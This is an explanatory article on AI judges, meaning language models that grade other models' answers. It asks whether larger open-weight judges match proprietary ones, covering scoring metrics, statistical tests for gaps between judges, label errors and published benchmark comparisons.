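# Open-weight and proprietary AI judges: does a larger model evaluate better?

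## What an AI judge is, and what "larger" and "stronger" mean

An AI judge is a language model that grades or compares the answers of other language models. A developer gives it a question, one or more answers and some instructions, and it returns a score, a ranking or the answer it prefers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) write this as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ) in their survey *From Generation to Judgment*, where J is the judge, each C is a candidate answer and R is the result. The judge can be an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, or a proprietary one, which is available only through its owner's service.

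AI judges exist because much of what people ask chatbots has no single right answer. A program can check a sum or test a piece of code, but it cannot determine whether a travel article is engaging. Older automatic measures, which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, fail when two good answers have few words in common. People can grade the answers, but this is slow and costs money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for using a model instead because the method scales and the model can write an explanation for a person to read.

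Developers also use the verdicts to train new models and to filter training data. Safety researchers use judges to flag harmful answers, and prompts meant to elicit them, in far more conversations than any staff could read. A bad judge can therefore misreport how good or safe a model is and, if its verdicts are used in training, pass its errors on to the next model.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

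In pairwise judging, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life and wants three examples. One assistant keeps repeating that the money supply will grow. The other describes effects on interest rates, inflation and jobs, and the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, picks that answer. Judges often favor an answer because of its position in the prompt, which is called position bias. Careful users therefore run each pair twice with the order swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. The number of comparisons grows quickly as models are added, and ten models already make 45 pairs for every question.

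Pointwise judging scores one answer on its own. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) had experts in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting write lists of criteria for long professional reports. One finance task is to write an investment memo about an organization that raises money for vaccines. One criterion is that the memo mentions how a breach of the organization's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The judge is given the memo and the criterion, and answers yes or no to whether the memo meets it.

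Reference-based judging adds a correct answer to the prompt. *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) had judges mark trivia answers "correct" or "incorrect" against a list of accepted answers. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98% of answers that named the wrong person, such as a list of the five Tudor monarchs with James I in place of Henry VIII. It rejected only 34% of under-specified answers, such as the same list with plain "Edward" for Edward VI. Some graders use a finer scale, such as the one in *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), which gives 0 for no match, 2 for a partial match and 4 for an exact match. That paper averaged the scores from two prompts that present the texts in different orders.

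The format can change how good a judge looks. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge pairs of answers to ten math questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials with the ordinary prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt also included a solution it had worked out beforehand without seeing the answers. A fair comparison of two judges therefore has to use the same prompt for both, and even then the prompt may suit one of them better.

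### How researchers score a judge

To call a verdict right or wrong, researchers need a reference label, the verdict they treat as true. It may come from people, from another AI or from an answer that a program can check. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pooled response pairs from 17 public datasets. People had labeled nine of them, AI models had labeled two, and the other six came with labels supplied by a benchmark. A judge's accuracy on such a pool is the share of items on which its verdict matches the label, so it partly measures agreement with other AI models. *JudgeProfile* also marked a verdict wrong if its software could not read it, which can lower accuracy by several points for a judge that formats its verdicts badly. When the labels come from people, accuracy is often called percentage agreement, as in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024).

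Accuracy misleads when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that experts mark 20 of 100 criteria as met and 80 as not met. A judge that outputs "not met" every time scores 80% and has detected nothing. Macro-F1 guards against this. For each verdict, one computes

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP counts the items to which judge and experts both gave that verdict, FP those to which only the judge gave it, and FN those to which only the experts did. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 values. For the lazy judge, F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, on "not met" and zero on "met", so its Macro-F1 is 0.44.

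ProfBench and several medical benchmarks, including *LiveMedBench* (2026), use Macro-F1. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also compares its automatic grader with physicians. Three senior physicians graded the same answers, and each received a Macro-F1 score measured against the other two. The grader passed if it scored about as well as the physicians.

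Cohen's kappa deals with the same problem by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters agree on 85% of items, and each marks about 72% of answers "correct". If they marked answers at random at those rates, both would choose "correct" about 52% of the time and "incorrect" about 8% of the time, so chance agreement is 60%. Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625, meaning the raters achieved 62.5% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A widely used scale from 1977 calls anything from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", though its cut-offs rest on opinion. It is better to compare kappa with how well people agree with each other on the same task. In Han and colleagues' data, the average kappa between two human annotators was 0.80.

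After the correction, 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70 if chance agreement is 50%, but only 0.25 if chance agreement is 80%. Thakur and colleagues found a similar gap with Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa. Meta's small Llama-3 8B agreed with people on well over 80% of answers, yet its pi was only 0.59. Some judges with more than 90% agreement still gave a model a total score more than ten points away from the score people gave it. One weakness of kappa is that it can be low even for raters who almost always agree, if nearly all items belong to one category. *LiveMedBench* switched to a different statistic for its physicians for this reason.

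Some studies instead report correlation, which measures whether a judge's scores rise and fall with human scores. A judge that is always too harsh by the same amount can correlate almost perfectly with people but rarely give the same score. Results on different measures are therefore not comparable, and a gap of a point or two on any of them may be noise in the sample or labels.

### What "larger" and "stronger" can mean

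"Larger" normally refers to the parameter count, the number of adjustable values in the network. A dense model uses all of its parameters for every token, the fragment of text it processes at each step. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of them, so it has two sizes, total and active. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, for example, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters and uses 17 billion per token, while the dense Qwen3.5-27B uses all of its 27 billion. The 397B model is almost fifteen times larger by total parameters, but the 27B model is larger by active parameters. Cao and colleagues measured an accuracy of 69.1% for the 397B model and 70.8% for the 27B model, so the larger model did slightly worse if size means total parameters and slightly better if it means active parameters.

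Models also differ by generation. A newer release can have the same number of parameters as an older one but differ in its training data or its post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model follows instructions and reasons. In ProfBench, moving from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, which is the same size, raised the judging score by 3.4 points, while moving to Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost six times the size, raised it by 0.9. Wang and colleagues credit the difference to better post-training. Comparing a large old model with a small new one therefore can't separate the effect of size from the effect of generation.

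"Stronger" usually means general ability, a model's average result on benchmarks where it answers questions, writes code or solves problems itself. Judging accuracy is how often a model grades other models' answers correctly. A stronger model can be a less accurate judge, even though being able to solve a problem should help it spot a wrong solution. In Han and colleagues' ranking of 54 judges by correlation with human scores, OpenAI's GPT-5-chat came 33rd, at 0.81. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from 2024 with far weaker general ability, came first, at 0.88.

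*Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) provides a stronger example, in which six judges graded translations from English into a formal logic. The most recent and most capable proprietary models were the worst judges when checked against a human audit, because they were too strict. GPT-5.4 gave its own translations an average score of 0.634, while an open-weight Llama model, whose scores matched the human audit, gave them 0.856. Both tasks are narrow, since one is a comparison with a known answer and the other uses a specialist notation, but they show that general ability cannot replace a measurement of judging accuracy.

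Owners of proprietary models mostly keep the sizes secret. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger judge from each of three families. Two of the families are open-weight, and their sizes are public. The Ministral 3 judges have 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the Gemma 3 judges have 4 and 12 billion. The paper lists the sizes of GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini as "undisclosed", so outsiders can infer which is larger only from the product names. Readers can therefore rarely check a claim that an open-weight judge is larger than a proprietary one.

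### Two claims about size

The idea that larger judges are better combines two claims. One is that a large open-weight model reliably judges better than a proprietary model that is stronger in general. The other is that within one model family, such as Qwen3.5, the larger model judges better.

Neither claim implies the other. Size could help in every family while proprietary models stayed ahead for other reasons, such as better training data. Or an open-weight judge could win because its post-training happened to suit grading, even if size contributed nothing. Comparing an open-weight judge with a proprietary one mixes the effects of size, data, generation and post-training, and the proprietary judge's size is usually unknown. Comparing judges within a family comes closer to isolating size because the developer and generation are the same, though the developer may not train every member in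 the same way. The sizes are also public if the weights are.

The practice of using the strongest proprietary model as a judge goes back largely to Zheng and colleagues in 2023. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time on open-ended questions, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties and verdicts that flipped when the answers swapped places. With those included, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and the experts and 63% among the experts. GPT-4 was also the most consistent judge. When two very similar answers swapped places, it kept its verdict in 65% of cases, compared with 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Anthropic's Claude-v1.

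This was good evidence that GPT-4 judged better than its rivals at the time, but those rivals were proprietary too. The only open-weight judge in the study was a 13-billion-parameter model, tested in a preliminary experiment. When each judge's firm verdicts were compared with votes from the public, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. GPT-4's advantage was mostly that it gave firm verdicts more often.

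Proprietary judges still often serve as the standard that others have to meet. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a study of how to put a model's internal states into words, required judging a very large number of outputs. Proprietary judges were expensive at that scale and made the results harder to reproduce, so the researchers looked for an open-weight model that agreed with stronger proprietary ones. They chose Qwen3-32B, whose rankings correlated strongly with those of GPT-4.1-mini and the larger Llama-3.3-70B. These correlations don't establish whether any of the three models ranked the outputs correctly.

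### How far open-weight models trail in general ability

The claim about open-weight and proprietary judges assumes that the proprietary model is stronger in general. This is still true of the best models, by a margin of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index that the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis built for comparing models over time. For each open-weight model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available proprietary model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, had 323 and was 177 days behind. The labs may have had private models at these levels sooner, as Raschka notes, but nobody outside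 the labs can use those models as judges.

Other estimates are roughly similar. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own index, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The blog post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may tune them more closely to tests that anyone can read, in which case the public benchmarks understate the lag.

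The order of the top models also depends on the index. When Kimi K3.1 Pro became available in October, Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that another Artificial Analysis score ranked it second, behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

Most studies of judges were published longer ago than these lags, so the "stronger" proprietary model in a comparison from 2024 or 2025 is now generally weaker than the best open-weight model.

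## How large a difference between two judges must be to count

Gaps between judges are often small. The two Qwen3.5 models that Cao and colleagues compared were 1.7 points apart, and in ProfBench a newer generation of Llama scored 3.4 points higher than an older one of the same size. Readers mostly have to work out for themselves whether such a gap is meaningful. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

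### Sampling error

A test set is a sample of the items a judge might face, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. For items that a judge gets either right or wrong, it is

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

where a is the judge's accuracy and n is the number of items. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends printing it next to every score. Going 1.96 standard errors up and down from the measured accuracy gives a 95% confidence interval. Intervals built this way contain the true accuracy in about 95% of samples.

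A judge that scores 68% on 200 items has a 95% confidence interval of about 6.5 points either way. For a judge that scores 70% on 11,765 items, it is about 0.8 points. Halving the interval takes four times as many items. For small samples, many statisticians prefer a slightly different formula, the Wilson interval. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) uses it for a judge that scored 68.0% on 200 items and reports a range of 61.2% to 74.1%.

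The formula assumes that the items are independent, which is often untrue in tests of judges. In ProfBench, a judge answers many yes-or-no questions about the same report, and if it misreads the report, it may get several of them wrong together. Miller found that accounting for such grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test that asks several questions about each passage.

### Two judges on the same items

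If both judges graded the same items, checking whether their confidence intervals overlap wastes information. Items that both got right or both got wrong don't affect the difference in their accuracy, so McNemar's test uses only the items that exactly one judge got right. If the judges are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that got such an item right.

Suppose judges A and B grade the same 500 items and score 70% and 67%. A alone is right on 40 items and B alone on 25, which gives A a lead of 15 items, or 3 percentage points. A fair coin tossed 65 times would split 40 to 25, or more unevenly, about 8% of the time. The p-value is therefore 0.08, and the lead is not significant at the usual threshold of 0.05. If one of B's 25 items had gone to A instead, the p-value would have been just under 0.05, so it makes little sense to treat the threshold as separating real differences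 from chance ones.

The same 3-point lead can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the judges disagree:

| A alone right | B alone right | Lead on 500 items | 95% interval for the lead | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 3 points | 1.1 to 4.9 | 0.004 |
| 40 | 25 | 3 points | −0.1 to 6.1 | 0.08 |
| 115 | 100 | 3 points | −2.7 to 8.7 | 0.34 |

The bottom row shows what to expect if the two judges' errors were independent. Real judges tend to make errors on the same items, so a paired test can usually detect smaller gaps than two separate intervals suggest. If a paper reports only the two accuracies, readers can't tell which row applies.

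Miller also gives a formula for planning a test. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap δ at the 0.05 threshold, one needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / δ²

items, where v is the variance of the item-by-item difference between the judges. If they split on 13% of items, as in the example with 40 and 25, a true gap of 3 points takes about 1,100 items and a gap of 1 point about 10,000. Many judge datasets are much smaller than that.

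A result that is not significant doesn't show that two judges are equal. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared Jev with three ordinary AI judges on nine sets of human-labeled items. Jev returns only probabilities for a fixed set of verdicts, while the ordinary judges explain each verdict in words. Of the 27 comparisons, 8 showed a significant difference. In another 8, the data were precise enough to place the gap within 5 points, which the paper counted as parity. The remaining 11 were inconclusive, so the data don't justify calling those judges "comparable".

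### Many tests at once

At a threshold of 0.05, a test comparing two equally good judges has a 5% chance of finding a "significant" difference. Across 20 independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one such false finding is 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. The first p-value that isn't below its threshold doesn't count as significant, and neither do any of the larger ones. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient and limits the expected share of reported differences that are false.

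Rao and Callison-Burch found 8 significant differences, 4 of which remained significant after Holm's correction. Yang and colleagues ran 18 paired tests comparing neighboring sizes of Qwen3 judges and successive MiniMax releases. After correction, only the difference between the judges with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters remained significant, on two of the four datasets.

The correction has to cover every comparison the researchers made, including any they left out of the paper. A ranking of nine models implies 36 comparisons. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied this correction to the published scores of nine models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Even with that many questions, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking (0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. The test was unpaired because only total scores were public, and a paired test might have found more of the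 gaps significant. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, had the answers to each question for a leaderboard of 395 open-weight models. Even without a correction, 391 of the 394 gaps between neighbors were not significant.

### Errors in the reference labels

The calculations so far treat the reference labels as true. Take items with two possible verdicts, and let each label be wrong with probability e, regardless of what the judge does. The judge matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so

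observed accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

where a is the judge's true accuracy. With e = 0.2, a perfect judge scores 80%. A judge with a true accuracy of 90% scores 74%, and one with 80% scores 68%, so a true gap of 10 points shows up as 6.

With such errors, the wrong judge gets credit for some of the items on which the two disagree, but the number of disagreements stays the same. The better judge still leads on average, but by less, so its lead is harder to detect. The number of items needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a study needs about 2.8 times as many items to detect a 6-point gap as a 10-point gap.

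A gap smaller than the label error rate can still count. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a test of whether models can write code with a given running time, makes this point about its own labels, about 16% of which may be wrong. Every model is scored against the same wrong labels, so much of their effect cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from another's. Simulating separate label errors for each model exaggerated the random variation in the gaps by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

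The formula also needs labels that err equally often on good and bad answers. Suppose half the answers are good, and the labelers reject 40% of the good ones but never accept a bad one. The overall error rate is still 20%. If two judges are both 90% accurate, but a lenient one accepts a fifth of the bad answers and a strict one rejects a fifth of the good ones, the lenient judge scores 70% against these labels and the strict one 78%. Researchers can check for this problem by having experts recheck a sample of items and measuring the two error rates separately. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses a small human-labeled sample in this way to correct a much larger number of AI labels.

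### When judge and labels share errors

The formula fails badly when the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the labels. If s is the share of items on which both are wrong, then for two possible verdicts

observed accuracy = a − e + 2s

If the errors are independent, s = e(1 − a), which gives the earlier formula. But with e = 0.2 again, a judge with a true accuracy of 80% that repeats half of the label errors (s = 0.1) scores 80%, while a judge with a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors still scores 74%. The less accurate judge scores 6 points higher, and adding more items would only make this wrong result look more certain.

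AI-made labels carry this risk because language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. The paper also tested what happens when one model's answers are treated as correct. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the labeling model, especially those from the same company, and lowered the scores of more accurate models. Labels from a proprietary model can therefore favor a judge from the same company and penalize any judge that is more accurate than the labeler.

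*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) has unusually good labels, but they show signs of the same problem. An Nvidia model, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, produced the labels by deciding whether answers matched a known solution, and people agreed with it on 97.5% of 3,212 checks. On four of the multiple-choice tests, people agreed with the labels between 96.3% and 96.9% of the time. Google's Gemma 3 12B, without any training on these labels, matched them 98.3% to 99.7% of the time on the same four tests. If Gemma's errors were independent of the labels' errors, it could not match the labels more often than the labels match the truth. This suggests that the two models share some errors, but it is not conclusive, because some of the disagreements were people's own mistakes or ambiguous answers. A score of 99% against AI labels therefore can't be read as 99% accuracy.

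Some of the difficulty remains even with human labels. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, 96% of the other judges' verdicts on Jev's most confident errors matched Jev's answer, compared with about 50% expected if errors were independent. The judges may share a blind spot, or the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions.

When AI labels are unavoidable, Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a smaller set of human labels to estimate the AI labels' bias and correct the result. In his simulations, tests on uncorrected AI scores gave too many false findings even when the AI agreed closely with people.

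### The best of many judges

When many judges are compared, the top score partly reflects luck. Suppose 20 judges all have a true accuracy of 70% and are tested on 200 items. Each score has a standard error of 3.2 points. The highest of 20 independent scores lies on average about 1.87 standard errors above their mean, so the winner would lead the average by about 6 points without being any better. With 11,765 items, the lead would be about 0.8 points.

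When judges grade the same items, chance affects their scores in some of the same ways, which reduces the effect. If the correlation between their scores is ρ, the lead is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 6 points to about 4. Yang and Chen express this as an equivalent number of independent tries. Their example is Meta, which privately tested 27 versions of Llama 4 before one release and published the best. Depending on how similar the versions are, 27 such versions inflate the top score as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would.

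A claim that the best open-weight judge beats the proprietary one is biased if the study tested more open-weight judges. If a study tests 20 open-weight judges and one proprietary judge, and all 21 are equally good and equally similar to one another, some open-weight judge has a 20 in 21 chance of coming out ahead, or about 95%, leaving ties aside. Even a proprietary judge that was truly 4 points better than all the others would, on average, trail the best of them by 2 points on 200 items if errors were independent. The bias favors the proprietary side when a study compares one open-weight judge with the best of several proprietary ones. Tuning the prompt for only one side also favors that side.

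Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated this effect on 14 real leaderboards, which rank models rather than judges. The top scores were too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest estimate came from a test with 81 models and only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 programming tasks, the estimate was 0.9 points, and 7 of the 13 records set in 2025 beat the previous one by less than that.

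The cleanest fix is to choose the winner on one half of the items and score it on the other. When Xu and colleagues did this, the winner's score on the half used to choose it was 2.4 points too high on average. Researchers can also name the judges they want to compare before seeing any results, or correct for all 20 comparisons. In the earlier example with 500 items and 65 disagreements, a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests raises the lead A needs from 3.4 to 5.4 points.

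### What a fair comparison reports

A reader can check most of this if the paper reports how many items only the first judge got right, how many only the second got right, and how many both graded. Both judges have to grade the same items, in both answer orders if the task is pairwise, and the paper should state how it counted ties and verdicts its software could not read. It should also give an interval for the difference between the judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that authors should say what the interval covers, since one that reflects only the choice of items leaves out variation between runs of the same judge. It also warns that when two judges are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the wrong one look better.

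The source of the labels matters as much as the number of items. If an AI labeled the items, the paper should name the model and report how often people agreed with its labels, preferably for good and bad answers separately. The paper should also list every judge, prompt and dataset the researchers tried, and identify which comparison they had planned in advance.

When a score averages several datasets, the smallest one can supply most of the noise. In one of Yang and Chen's examples, a score gave equal weight to a test with 14,042 questions and one with 1,319, and the smaller test accounted for 91% of the random variation. A judge benchmark that gives a 200-item dataset the same weight as a 2,000-item one has the same weakness, so a paper that uses it should report results for each dataset.

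A real difference between judges can also matter little for a given purpose. *Pair Difficulty Matters* simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but made their errors in different places. Judges whose errors were spread evenly over all pairs recovered the human ranking much better than those that erred mostly on pairs far apart in quality. For ranking models, a judge's accuracy on clearly unequal pairs may therefore matter more than a few points of overall accuracy.

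## Broad comparisons of open-weight and proprietary judges

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 compared open-weight and proprietary judges in the most direct way, by having many of both grade the same items and scoring the judges against the same labels. None isolates the effect of size, but they test whether a large open-weight judge reliably beats a generally stronger proprietary one.

### Answers checked against a known solution

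Han and colleagues tested the most judges of any study, with 43 open-weight models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and 11 proprietary ones. The 1,994 reference-based items come from six question-answering datasets, whose sources include encyclopedia passages, technical support and company documents. Three trained annotators scored every item, and a judge's kappa is the average of its kappas with each annotator.

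| Judge | Access | Kappa with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | open-weight | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open-weight | 0.812 |
| Llama 3 70B | open-weight | 0.811 |
| GPT-4.5 | proprietary | 0.806 |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 0.792 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | open-weight | 0.790 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | proprietary | 0.768 |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 0.728 |
| GPT-5-chat | proprietary | 0.720 |

The top four judges agreed with the annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with each other (0.801). This can happen because people make scattered mistakes, and a judge that makes fewer will agree with each person more often than two people agree with each other. Han and colleagues point out that it could also mean the judge ignores subtleties on which people reasonably differ.

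The top open-weight judge's lead over GPT-4.5 is small enough that the result is best read as a tie. The lead is at most 0.007, and with about 2,000 items the standard error of a kappa near 0.8 is roughly 0.01. The open-weight group also had an advantage in numbers, with 43 judges to 11. If all 54 were equally good and their errors independent, the best open-weight judge would beat the best proprietary one by about 0.6 standard errors on average, or 0.006. The judges clearly weren't equally good, so the real advantage from numbers was smaller.

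Further down, the gaps are much larger than the noise. GPT-5-chat scored 0.091 below Llama 3 70B and slightly below Llama 3.1 8B, which got 0.730. OpenAI's models ranged from 0.703 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.806 for GPT-4.5. Newer ones were not consistently better, since GPT-5-chat scored about the same as the original GPT-4. On this task, scores differed far more among OpenAI's models than between the best open-weight judge and the best proprietary one. About half of each group (22 of the 43 open-weight judges and 5 of the 11 proprietary ones) passed the study's two tests, which required a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores and a kappa close to or above the level of human agreement.

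The main weakness is that only four models wrote the answers: Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia's Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 70B, and Mixtral-8x22B. Mixtral-8x22B therefore came first in a test that included its own answers, and the Llama judges graded answers from closely related models. It is unclear whether this raised or lowered the judges' scores. A judge that is too generous to related models will agree less with people, but familiarity with their phrasing may help it tell whether an answer matches the reference. Han and colleagues did not score the judges separately for each writer, so their published data can't show which effect was larger. Gemma 3 27B's result is easier to interpret because no Gemma model wrote any of the answers, and it still finished level with GPT-4.5 and well ahead of GPT-5-chat.

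The other clear open-weight win is in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, where a Llama judge came closest to the experts in grading translations into formal logic. The choice of judge affected one of the paper's main comparisons, between open-weight models fine-tuned for the task and proprietary models that saw only a few examples. The fine-tuned models scored higher on average across all six judges, but the two groups were level under the Llama judge. The stricter judges had marked down faithful paraphrases, which lowered the proprietary models' scores more. A team using only the newest proprietary judges would have reported an advantage for its fine-tuned models that the experts' labels don't support.

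### Professional reports

In ProfBench, judges check long reports against criteria written by experts. This takes more reading than checking a short answer, although the experts have already done part of the work by writing the criteria. The benchmark has 80 tasks from 38 experts, who each spent 10 to 20 hours on a task. OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote a report for every task, and the expert marked whether each report met each criterion, producing 7,347 labels. Two more experts regraded 1,127 of them, and agreement was very high, at 0.912 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Wang and colleagues tested the judges on half of the data, about 3,670 labels, and kept the other half private.

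They scored the judges in two ways. The first is Macro-F1. The second also penalizes a judge for treating the three writers unequally. For each writer, one takes the share of criteria the judge accepted and subtracts the share the expert accepted. The bias index is the largest of these three differences minus the smallest, and

overall score = Macro-F1 − bias index

The two scores give different winners among judges that answer with a single token, "Yes" or "No":

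| Judge | Access | Macro-F1 | Bias index | Overall | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | open-weight | 77.6 | 2.4 | 75.2 | $0.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | open-weight | 77.3 | 2.2 | 75.1 | $0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open-weight | 76.7 | 2.6 | 74.1 | $0.22 |
| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 76.3 | 0.9 | 75.4 | $11.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | proprietary | 75.2 | 5.0 | 70.2 | $20.06 |

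GPT-4.1 was too lenient a judge, but by a similar amount for each model it evaluated. The share of criteria it accepted was 5.5 points too high for o3, 5.0 for Grok 4 and 4.6 for DeepSeek-R1. Equal leniency toward all models does little harm if the aim is to rank them. Kimi K2 agreed with the experts more often than GPT-4.1 did, but its leniency was less even, at 7.1 points for o3 and 4.7 for Grok 4.

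Both rankings are uncertain. A Macro-F1 near 77 on 3,670 labels has a standard error of about 0.7 points, or more if one accounts for many criteria belonging to the same report, so Kimi K2's 1.3-point lead over GPT-4.1 could be chance. The bias index is noisier because each writer accounts for only about 1,220 labels. For a judge that errs on 23% of them, each of the three differences has a standard error of about 1.4 points. If those errors were independent, an unbiased judge would have an average bias index of about 2.3. A judge probably makes some of the same errors on all three reports for a task, which would lower this figure, but the gap between 0.9 and 2.4 is still weak evidence that GPT-4.1 is less biased. The two open-weight judges are best described as level with GPT-4.1 at less than a tenth of the price. They may even have been at a slight disadvantage, because Wang and colleagues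 chose the prompt's wording by testing it on GPT-4.1.

The ranking also changes with the subject. Kimi K2 led GPT-4.1 by 4.4 points on physics reports and trailed it by 2.7 on finance reports.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest overall score, 78.2, among judges that reason before answering. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 76.7 when set to reason briefly, which equals GPT-5's best result. Wang and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b did better with long reasoning on physics, chemistry and questions of style, and with short reasoning on everything else. A judge that switches between the two settings accordingly also scored 78.2, and cost $0.70 to run compared with $41.46 for Gemini.

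This tie is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers picked the mixture after seeing the scores and reported its result on the same items, so some of the extra 1.5 points is probably luck. They also did not look for a similar mixture for GPT-5 or o3, which have the same kind of setting. A run on the private half of the data would show how much of the gain is real.

### The same models as writers

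Wang and colleagues also had many of these models write the reports, which lets readers compare general ability on a task with the ability to judge it. The gpt-oss-120b judge graded the reports by the experts' criteria, with more weight on the important ones.

| Model | Access | Writing score | Judging Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (long reasoning) | proprietary | 65.9 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 60.3 | 79.2 |
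| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 56.8 | 76.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b (long reasoning as judge) | open-weight | 54.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | open-weight | 54.2 | 77.3 |
| Kimi K2 (September 2025) | open-weight | 51.3 | 77.0 |

All three proprietary models write better reports than all three open-weight ones, and the six models' writing scores span almost 15 points. Their judging scores are within 3 points of each other, with proprietary and open-weight models mixed in the ranking. GPT-5 is 11 points better than gpt-oss-120b at writing the reports but no better at grading them. Writing and judging are scored on different scales, so the two gaps can't be compared exactly, but the change in ranking doesn't depend on the scale. A proprietary judge didn't create the gap in writing, since gpt-oss-120b also scored its own reports lower than GPT-5's.

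A likely reason is that the criteria contain most of the expertise. To write a good memo on vaccine bonds, a model has to infer that a breach of the liquidity policy could hurt the credit rating, while a judge only has to check whether the memo mentions this. A stronger model may therefore have much less of an advantage as a judge once someone has written down what to look for.

### Preferences without a reference answer

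Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, gave judges no such help. They used 2,205 pairs of answers to everyday requests in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. A human annotator picked the better answer or declared a tie on five criteria: relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Twelve judges then did the same. The judges' scores are low because there are three possible verdicts and people declared far more ties than the judges did.

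Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average Macro-F1 (49.4), ahead of GPT-5 (46.8) and the open-weight Qwen3-32B (46.5). The open-weight DeepSeek-V3 (45.2) beat Claude Sonnet 4 (44.3), and GPT-4o mini (34.8) scored below every open-weight judge with 32 billion parameters or more. On overall quality, the criterion closest to an ordinary pairwise comparison, Qwen3-32B scored highest (51.0), followed by GPT-5 (49.8) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (49.1).

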